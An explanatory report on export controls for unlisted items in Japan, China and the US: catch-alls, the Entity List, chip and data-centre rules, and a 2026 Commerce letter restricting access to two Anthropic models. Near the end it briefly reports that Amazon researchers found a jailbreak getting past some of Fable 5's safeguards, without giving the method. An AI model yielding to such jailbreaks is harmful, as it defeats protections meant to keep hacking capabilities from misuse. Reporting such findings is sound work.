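Japan's catch-all control is based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Export Trade Control Order lists specific goods in the first 15 rows of a table, and row 16 covers everything else except food, timber and a few other products. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) can notify an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. Otherwise, exporters must check what they know about the use and the user, and apply for a licence if it suggests a weapons programme. METI also publishes a list of foreign organisations of concern, and a sale to one of them needs a licence unless it is clear that the goods will not contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

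Until 2025 these checks mattered mainly for weapons of mass destruction. Where the concern was conventional weapons, a company selling unlisted goods to a country not under a UN arms embargo needed a licence only if METI notified it. Since a revision took effect on 9 October 2025, exporters have had to check both the use and the user when they sell certain unlisted goods that METI considers especially useful for conventional weapons. For other row 16 goods going to countries not under a UN arms embargo, exporters still need a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only if METI notifies them.

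The revision also changed the rules for exports to Group A, the trusted trading partners that include the United States and most of western Europe. The catch-all did not previously apply to these exports, but METI can now require a licence if it suspects that the buyer will pass the goods on.

Japan's catch-all in effect contains a short list of goods whose exporters must investigate their customers. Most other exporters can rely on METI to warn them about conventional weapons. Japan also has no embargo condition like the one in Article 4. The sounding rocket with a range of 295 km, sold to an army under no embargo for use with conventional warheads, falls outside the catch-alls of all four regimes and the EU, but METI could require a licence for it by sending a notice.

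### China

Article 12 of China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, contains a catch-all for goods, technology and services that are not on a control list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the export might endanger national security and interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or be used for terrorism. "Should know" is stricter than the EU's standard, which requires awareness, because a company that failed to notice obvious signs can be liable. The reference to national interests also makes the clause wider than any of the European ones, and officials could apply it to a sale that has nothing to do with weapons. Exporters who are unsure whether they need a licence can ask the authorities, who must answer promptly.

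Chinese law also applies to some transactions abroad. Regulations on dual-use items that took effect in December 2024 allow the Ministry of Commerce to control goods made in other countries if they contain specified Chinese dual-use items or if their makers used specified Chinese technology. On 9 October 2025 the ministry used this power for rare earths, a group of metals important for magnets and electronics, in its Announcement No. 61. The announcement required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made products if Chinese rare earth materials made up at least 0.1% of their value. A company in Germany could have needed a Chinese licence to sell a magnet to a customer in the United States.

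The announcement combined this rule on foreign production with controls on users and uses. The ministry said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, and would decide case by case on licences for materials used to make the most advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. In November 2025, after talks with the United States, China suspended the announcement until 10 November 2026. The requirements have applied since that date unless the ministry extended the suspension.

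The July 2026 ban on supplying 14 EU entities did not depend on that announcement. Under the ban, a Dutch distributor that sold a listed Chinese component to Rheinmetall in Germany would break Chinese law, even though EU rules normally require no licence for sales between member countries.

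## Controls on unlisted items in United States law

American rules on unlisted items combine most of the approaches found in Europe, Japan and China. Exporters must judge their customers for themselves, officials can impose further requirements by notice, and some rules apply to goods made abroad. BIS applies these rules through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the Act as the basis for regulating exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and for restricting exports to foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy.

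Most goods that the US control list does not describe belong to a residual class called EAR99, and exporters usually need no licence for them. But controls on uses and users still apply to American items in this class, as Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, points out. Most of these controls are in Part 744 of the EAR. An exporter of an unlisted item has to work through six questions:

1. Does US law apply to the item? It does if the item is in the United States or originated there, and in some cases if a foreign company made it with American technology.
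2. Is the item for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use? (Sections 744.2 to 744.4)
3. Is it for a military or military-intelligence use or user in certain countries? (Sections 744.21 and 744.22)
4. Is the recipient on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need special licensing? (Sections 744.11 and 744.16)
5. Is a US person supporting a weapons programme or a military intelligence service, even if no American item is involved? (Section 744.6)
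6. Has BIS told the exporter that it needs a licence?

If the answer to the first question is no, most of the other controls do not apply, but the one on US persons still may. The exporter generally needs a licence if the answer to any of the later questions is yes. If several sections apply, it must meet the requirements of all of them.

### Weapons and military uses

| Section | Use or user | Destinations | Items covered |
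|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear activities outside international safeguards, and sensitive fuel-cycle plants even under safeguards | All except a set of named countries | Any |
| 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, or of any range if they are for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Countries of missile concern for the range test, and nearly all countries for the delivery test | Any |
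| 744.4 | Chemical or biological weapons, and whole plants for making listed precursors | All for weapons, and countries outside the Australia Group for plants | Any |
| 744.21 | Military uses and military users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela | Any for Belarus and Russia, and only specified items for the other five |
| 744.22 | Military-intelligence uses and users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and several others, including Iran and North Korea | Any |

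The nuclear rule goes further than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's clause, which covers only explosives. *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires an American company to get a licence if it knows its valves are for an enrichment plant, even one under safeguards.

The chemical and biological rule originally applied only to certain countries of concern. BIS's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended it to every destination, in line with the Australia Group's catch-all. Under BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, officials review each license application individually and refuse it if the export would contribute materially to such weapons.

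The missile rule can require a licence because an exporter lacks information. Suppose an American company learns that a customer in a country of missile concern will use its machine to make rocket motors. If the customer shows that its rockets fly only 250 km and will not carry weapons of mass destruction, eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* requires no licence. If the company cannot determine the rockets' range or intended use, it needs a licence. In Germany, by contrast, a company can sometimes avoid a duty by asking fewer questions.

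The military rule is much looser for China than for Russia. Under BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter needs a licence to sell anything to the Russian armed forces, including the barracks generator engines that the EU's definition leaves out. An exporter needs a licence under this section to sell the same engines to the Chinese army only if they are among the specified items or BIS has sent a notice. The definition of a military user also covers national police and any company whose work is meant to support military uses. BIS publishes an incomplete list of military users, and exporters must identify the others themselves.

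BIS added the separate rule on military intelligence in January 2021 through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers every item subject to the EAR, for China as well as Russia, and officials presume they will refuse a licence. The named users include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

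These rules let the government shorten its control list while still controlling the riskiest sales. In a 2026 rule on drones, BIS raised the endurance at which certain models need a licence for national security reasons from 30 minutes to three hours. It kept the military end-use and end-user controls on the drones that no longer needed that licence. Exporters could sell to civilian customers more easily but had to do more to distinguish them from military ones.

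### The knowledge test

Most of these rules depend on what the exporter knows. The EAR define "knowledge" to include not only certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning the facts. The EU's guidelines on surveillance exports, by contrast, require positive knowledge.

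In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase "high probability" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it harder for a careless exporter to claim ignorance. The definition in force in August 2026 still used "high probability".

Under the EAR's guidance on applying the test, an exporter may normally rely on what a customer tells it and has no general duty to investigate. This changes if the exporter comes across a "red flag", a circumstance that suggests an improper use, user or destination. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags are a customer who declines routine installation, a freight company named as the final destination, and a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the product's use.

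The American test differs. Suppose an American company received the same enquiry about a filament-winding machine as the Swedish and German companies. The unnamed factory and the suspicious dimensions are both red flags, so the company must ask about them. It may not tell its sales staff to avoid the subject. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge.

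If the buyer names a real cylinder factory and explains the dimensions, the sale can go ahead. If the buyer remains evasive, the company should, under the guidance, either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. In the United States, unlike in Sweden, suspicion alone does not create a licence requirement, but a company that ships without resolving its suspicion risks a finding that it knew about the missile programme.

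The guidance does not change the law, but an exporter that ignores several red flags leaves evidence of conscious disregard, which can meet the definition of knowledge. If a buyer has a convincing cover story, however, there are no red flags and the exporter has no duty to investigate further. To stop that sale, the government has to act on its own information, either by listing the buyer or by sending the exporter a notice.

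### The Entity List and half-owned companies

The Entity List names foreign organisations whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items need a licence. Exporters therefore only need to check whether a customer is listed, without assessing what it plans to do. A committee with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides which organisations to add or remove.

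The Chinese AI chip company Cambricon is one example. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, BIS listed it for allegedly trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation.

*BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that restrictions on a listed company did not traditionally extend to its subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore place an order through a subsidiary with a different name, and an exporter with no other reason for concern could fill it. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule to close this gap. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, the rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. A joint venture owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered, because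 their combined stake is 55%.

The Treasury Department already applied a similar 50% rule to its sanctions. But the change meant exporters had to trace their customers' owners, and it took effect immediately. According to Fenwick, companies without ready access to ownership information found it hard to comply.

The rule lasted about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after trade talks in which China agreed to suspend its October restrictions on rare earths, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two countries. China likewise added two months to its own suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according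 to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the US restrictions therefore apply only to listed entities and addresses. BIS has not considered the public comments on the ownership rule but says it will use them in later rulemaking.

S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added no entity to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by a count from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The gap began around the time of the trade talks, which may help explain it. The list becomes less useful the longer it goes without additions, because new procurement companies do not appear on it.

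### Goods made abroad

US controls can cover re-exports of American goods and also goods made abroad with American components, usually if the components exceed 25% of the goods' value. China's suspended rule on rare earths set the threshold at 0.1%.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to a product with no American components at all. It depends on how a foreign company made the product. There are several versions, each with two conditions:

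- The product must come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does.
- The product must have a specified destination, use or user.

A chip factory in Taiwan might make a processor for the Chinese company that designed it. All the materials come from Asia, but the factory etches the silicon with American machines. If the machines and the processor meet the conditions of one version of the rule, the factory needs a US licence to deliver the processor, even though nothing in the shipment has ever been in the United States. The rule matters so much for semiconductors because advanced chip factories depend heavily on American equipment.

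BIS can apply a version of the rule to individual companies on the Entity List by adding a footnote to their entries. It did this to Cambricon with footnote 4, a designation it created in October 2022. According to CSET, footnote 4 covers even ordinary commercial items made abroad with American technology or equipment, if a company with that designation is involved in the transaction. It therefore combines a control on the user with a control on foreign production.

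Under the guidance on red flags, an order to a chip maker also raises a red flag if it comes from a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and is for a product that will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A factory that makes the most advanced chips must resolve the red flag, or it may need a licence. American law thus requires foreign manufacturers to investigate their customers.

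### What US persons may not do

Section 744.6 controls what people do, so it does not require some link between the product and American technology, as the foreign direct product rule does. BIS's *§ 734.5 Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* applies the regulations to certain activities of US persons "wherever located". US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States.

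The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires U.S. persons to have a licence to "support" chemical or biological weapons anywhere, nuclear explosives or missiles in specified countries, or the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other states. Support includes shipping foreign goods, arranging such shipments, and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of these uses or users. An American engineer in Dubai who advises a foreign missile programme on setting up German machines may need a licence, even if the United States has no jurisdiction over the machines.

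In October 2022 BIS used this section against China's semiconductor industry by publishing a notice that all US persons needed a licence for certain work with foreign-made items at Chinese plants that produce advanced chips. The notice covers delivering the items, authorising their delivery and servicing them, but excludes clerical work. It also exempts individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a specified group of friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of their employer. For example, an American technician could service a Dutch machine for its Dutch manufacturer but would need a licence to do the same job for a Chinese maintenance company.

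Congress widened the underlying power in December 2022. According to CSET, BIS may now control support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service, whereas the law previously referred only to military intelligence. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* proposed new restrictions under this power in 2024, but section 744.6 did not include them as of August 2026.

### "Is informed" letters

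BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell exporters that they need a licence, whereas all the rules described so far require exporters to work this out for themselves. Paragraphs in at least nine sections of Part 744 allow BIS to inform a person that a specific transaction needs a licence. A notice can also cover all exports of specified items to a certain end user.

For a letter about the weapons and military uses, BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item in a prohibited activity or divert it to one, which requires judging how serious the risk is. For a letter about the activities of US persons, it need only find that an activity "could involve" prohibited support, so a possibility is enough. People often use "could involve" for all letters, although it applies only to this second kind. Both standards are lower than the one for exporters, who must be aware of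 at least a high probability. BIS can therefore act on incomplete intelligence, but a letter may rest on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

BIS can also use notices to require licences for items that the general rules omit. Exporters themselves must check for military uses in China only when the item is one of those specified in the rules, but BIS can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it finds an unacceptable risk of military use there.

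Even if the buyer of the American filament-winding machine raises no red flags, US intelligence may identify the buyer as a front for a missile programme. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can then tell the manufacturer by telephone that the sale needs a licence. Written confirmation must follow within two working days. BIS applies these notices to exports in transit, so if the machine has already left, the manufacturer may not proceed with the transaction until it has a licence.

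BIS does not have to publish the letter, so the public may learn of it only if the recipient or an official discloses it. The letter binds only the companies that receive it. A competitor that makes the same machine and knows nothing about the missile programme can still sell it to the same buyer until BIS contacts the competitor too. BIS can avoid this by publishing a notice that applies to everyone, as it did for US persons in the chip industry, but the buyer will then also learn of the restriction.

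BIS can send a letter or publish a rule without consulting the public first, because ECRA exempts export controls from the usual requirements to propose a rule, invite comments and delay its effective date. BIS (2026) issued the November rule on data centres as an interim final rule, which an agency adopts before considering public comments. ECRA also excludes these decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies. A company contesting a letter in court would have to argue on other grounds, such as that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

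Other departments have less influence over letters than over licences or the Entity List. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, was asked about the June letter to Anthropic at a congressional hearing in July 2026. He said that letters do not require formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications. BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement without their sign-off, though they can still influence whether the company gets a licence. This makes letters faster than committee decisions but removes a check on errors. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the congressional committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

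The notice paragraphs set no time limit on letters, so a letter can remain in force after the intelligence behind it has become outdated. BIS can withdraw or narrow a letter, as it did about two and a half weeks after writing to Anthropic, or replace it with a published rule, as it did in October 2022 after writing to chip makers. It can also grant a licence, which allows the transaction but leaves the requirement in place for later ones.

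### Section 4817 and emerging technologies

Congress also gave the government a way to control new technologies because of what they are. Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code (section 1758 of the 2018 defence law that contains ECRA) requires a continuing process, run by several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The process must include a period for public comment. Cremean lists three factors that officials have to consider:

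- how far other countries have developed the technology
- how controls would affect its development in the United States
- how effective controls would be in limiting its spread abroad

Once the government has identified a technology, BIS must establish appropriate controls. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must also propose that the relevant multilateral regime control the technology. If the regime has not done so after three years, the government may reconsider whether to continue the US control alone. Congress thus allowed for the regimes' slow pace, but still preferred multilateral controls to unilateral ones.

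Section 4817 allows BIS to impose interim controls while it prepares a permanent rule, for example by informing a person that an export needs a licence. Such a notice resembles a letter under Part 744, but for a Part 744 letter BIS must connect the export with a weapon, a military user or another specified concern. An interim control under section 4817 depends on the technology, so it could cover a sale to a harmless customer.

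The government has made little use of this section for AI. Cremean found that in the six years after ECRA became law, the government had been slow to adopt list-based controls on AI, although it had flagged AI as a high-risk emerging technology. Most of the controls it adopted concerned hardware, and the few on software covered narrow categories. The government appears able to impose interim controls only on technologies it has identified through the public comment process. To restrict an AI model that it has not identified in this way, it needs another legal basis, such as a notice under Part 744.

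## Controlling what data centres do with AI chips

The United States has controlled frontier AI mainly through chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors that few companies can make. BIS began in 2022 with letters to two chip designers, then added their most powerful chips to the control list. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. In November 2026 BIS responded by making the licence depend on whom the data centre serves.

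### From letters to rules

The restrictions became public on 1 September 2022. They stopped Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, from selling their high-end products to China without a licence. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes several weeks of confusion and criticism before the government announced its full policy on 7 October.

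The October rule replaced the letters with a list entry for advanced chips. It also created two end-use controls in section 744.23 of the EAR. One covered supercomputers in China, defined as machines able to perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within a volume of about 1,180 cubic metres. Exporters needed a licence for many chips and computers meant for such a machine, including chips too slow for the new list entry.

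The other rule covered Chinese plants making advanced chips, such as logic chips of the 14/16-nanometre generation or better. An exporter needed a licence to send such a plant anything subject to US law, even an unlisted spare part. An exporter that knew a plant made chips but could not tell which kind still needed a licence to send it listed chipmaking equipment and materials.

The list entry had the same weakness as the missile regime's range threshold. It applied only to chips that were fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400, left its arithmetic speed unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for treating connection speed as a bottleneck. Manufacturers could understate the speed or make it adjustable after the sale, and buyers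 could compensate for weaker chips by using more of them, though very inefficiently.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed from the control list entry and relied on processing performance and its density on the chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing performance of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which the entry would have covered it. In April 2025 the government again used a notice to control a chip that the list left out, informing Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China.

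The 2023 changes also included an end-user control. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. The control therefore covered a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian company's data centre with Chinese tenants.

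In May 2025, BIS tried to deal with data centres' tenants by issuing guidance. It warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. US persons who supported such training might need one too. But the guidance only interpreted the existing catch-alls, which concern weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A supplier that knew its customer had a Chinese tenant, but not what the tenant's model was for, could reasonably conclude that it needed no licence.

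### The November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, section 744.24 has required a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter knows that they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement doesn't depend on a military purpose. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson describes the rule as applying to data centres in those countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it applies to data centres "wherever located".

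Section 744.24 applies to chips that are already on the control list, so it is not a catch-all. It requires a licence for a particular use of those chips, even in countries to which exporters can otherwise ship them freely. Chips below the parameters of the list entry fall outside the section, however many a customer rents. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the section also covers computers containing the chips, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

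"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, and the exporter must have it at the time of the transaction. Direct and indirect access both count, so a data centre cannot avoid the rule by renting to a reseller it knows will serve a Chinese company.

A data centre may also find Chinese customers long after buying its chips. US rules treat a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. The owner or operator therefore needs a licence before providing Chinese customers with computing power above the threshold, whether or not it took part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid this requirement, because the usual 25% allowance for American components does not apply here, as Morrison Foerster notes.

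BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these services outright.

### Working out the threshold

A volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform in a second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

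1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

This matches the CSET estimate quoted in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025). Dividing the threshold by it gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer can therefore rent 757 H100s, with a total of 11,984,824 TPP, without reaching the threshold. One more takes the total to 12,000,656.

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. At that speed, 334 chips exceed the threshold. Nvidia sells chips of this generation in racks of 72, so five racks would be enough. Because the threshold is set in computing power, the number of chips a customer can rent without exceeding it will keep falling as chips get faster.

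Suppose a supplier sells H100s to a data centre in Norway and knows what the data centre plans to do with them:

| The data centre's plan | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| Rent 700 chips to a company in Shenzhen | No. The total is 11,082,400 TPP |
| Rent 800 chips to that company | Yes. The total is 12,665,600 TPP |
| Rent it 700 chips, while a linked data centre in Sweden rents it 100 | Yes. The two totals count together |
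| Rent 800 chips to the company's Norwegian subsidiary | Yes. The ultimate parent is in China |
| Rent 800 chips to the company to recommend products in its shopping app | No. Commercial recommender systems are exempt |

If the data centre first rented the 800 chips to a Norwegian bank and switched to the Shenzhen company a year later, the supplier would not have needed a licence under this section, but the operator would need one for the switch.

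Data centres count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together, and to consider keeping the computing power for these customers separate. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work well enough for running many copies of a finished model, but less well for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites for that purpose could make them linked.

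The threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. In January 2025, Transformer reported estimates that developers had trained the leading models on the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s and were preparing clusters of about 100,000. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more operations than that, under a list entry that the November rule formally removed.

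### Existing services and the recommender exemption

Some data centres were already providing this much computing power to such companies when BIS published the rule. They have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily recover chips already abroad, but operators will need to buy newer ones to stay competitive.

The exemption for recommender systems covers the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese retailers and social media companies can therefore keep renting chips abroad for this purpose. But the exemption depends on what the customer runs, and a company could use the same chips to train a language model at night. The operator would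 then need a licence if the total was above the threshold, but it might not notice that the customer's use had changed.

### Support, criticism and replies

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* similarly calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies.

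These arguments show why controlling shipments alone was not enough, but not why the limit should be 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up data centres as points on which industry should comment. A company renting 800 H100s to run a customer service chatbot has far fewer chips than it would need to train a frontier model, yet its data centre needs a licence. BIS can reply that it wants to control the running of advanced models as well as their training, including for cyber-espionage and weapons design, and that a limit set at the size of a frontier cluster would encourage customers to rent many smaller ones. These are reasons for a low threshold, but they do not justify 12,000,000 TPP in particular.

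The same institute also criticised a policy of allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, because the sales would give China more high-end chips and help it develop better frontier models. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. If such sales continue on a large scale, restricting rentals abroad will achieve less.

Due diligence may be the larger burden. BIS requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the countries concerned directly or indirectly own or control them. Exporters had trouble tracing ownership under the 50% rule that BIS suspended in November 2025, and a cloud provider may have thousands of customers, some of them resellers. The threshold reduces this burden because a provider can concentrate on the few customers that rent hundreds of chips.

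The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. A supplier selling to a Malaysian company must apply even if it knows nothing about the company's tenants, and officials can investigate the tenants before the chips leave. For the data centre in Norway, officials depend on the supplier or the operator to recognise that a licence is needed.

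Lawyers also dispute the government's account of the earlier law. The rule makes assertions about the legal status of past data centre deployments that gave these companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster describes those assertions as "significant but contestable". The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. Wiley concludes that until November 2026 US controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

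BIS could point out that some past deployments may have broken earlier rules. Since 2023 a supplier has needed a licence if the chips themselves were for a Chinese-owned company, and under the 2025 guidance it might have needed one if it knew that a tenant's model was for weapons or military intelligence. But neither rule covers an ordinary rental to a commercial customer. BIS itself calls section 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension" of existing ones, which supports Wiley's reading for such rentals.

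Even the 2023 requirement was disputed. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a worldwide licence requirement, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters asked whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) of 31 May, BIS said that they did, because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

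Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raised the possibility that Chinese companies had bought chips without licences during an 18-month gap, and reported that officials disputed whether a gap had existed. Based on the dates in the guidance, any gap could have lasted about 16 months at most. The guidance also allowed bona fide data centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice", which makes it harder to argue that they should have stopped using them before the November rule.

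Some people also objected to how the government made the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen this happen before. Companies could not comment before the interim final rule took effect, but they can do so until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licences. Advance consultation might have produced a better-justified threshold, but it would also have given data centres time to stock up on chips.

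Section 744.24 still controls the supply and use of chips, and does not make renting out computing power an export in itself. A bill that the House passed on 12 January 2026 would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, without tying the requirement to a sale of chips or a change in their use.

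## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, five months before the rule on data centres, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction lasted 18 days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

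### The voluntary review ordered on 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models before release. The government would have access for up to 30 days before a model went to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

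The framework applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new AI models. This limits only what officials may do under that section. Another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls.

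### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, almost eight weeks before the framework was due. They share the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

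Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Amazon had mixed interests because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but Rasser also describes it as a competitor.

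Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

Suppose three colleagues in Ohio were using Fable 5 that afternoon: an American, a Canadian with permanent residence, and a Canadian on a work visa. Under US export rules, only the third is a foreign person. The first two could lawfully have kept using the model, but Anthropic could not tell them from the third. HSF Kramer notes that the company later changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality.

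### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main requirement. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". This included deemed exports, so Anthropic also needed a licence to cover its own foreign employees in the United States.

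According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic had to apply through BIS's online licensing portal and mention the letter in its application. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

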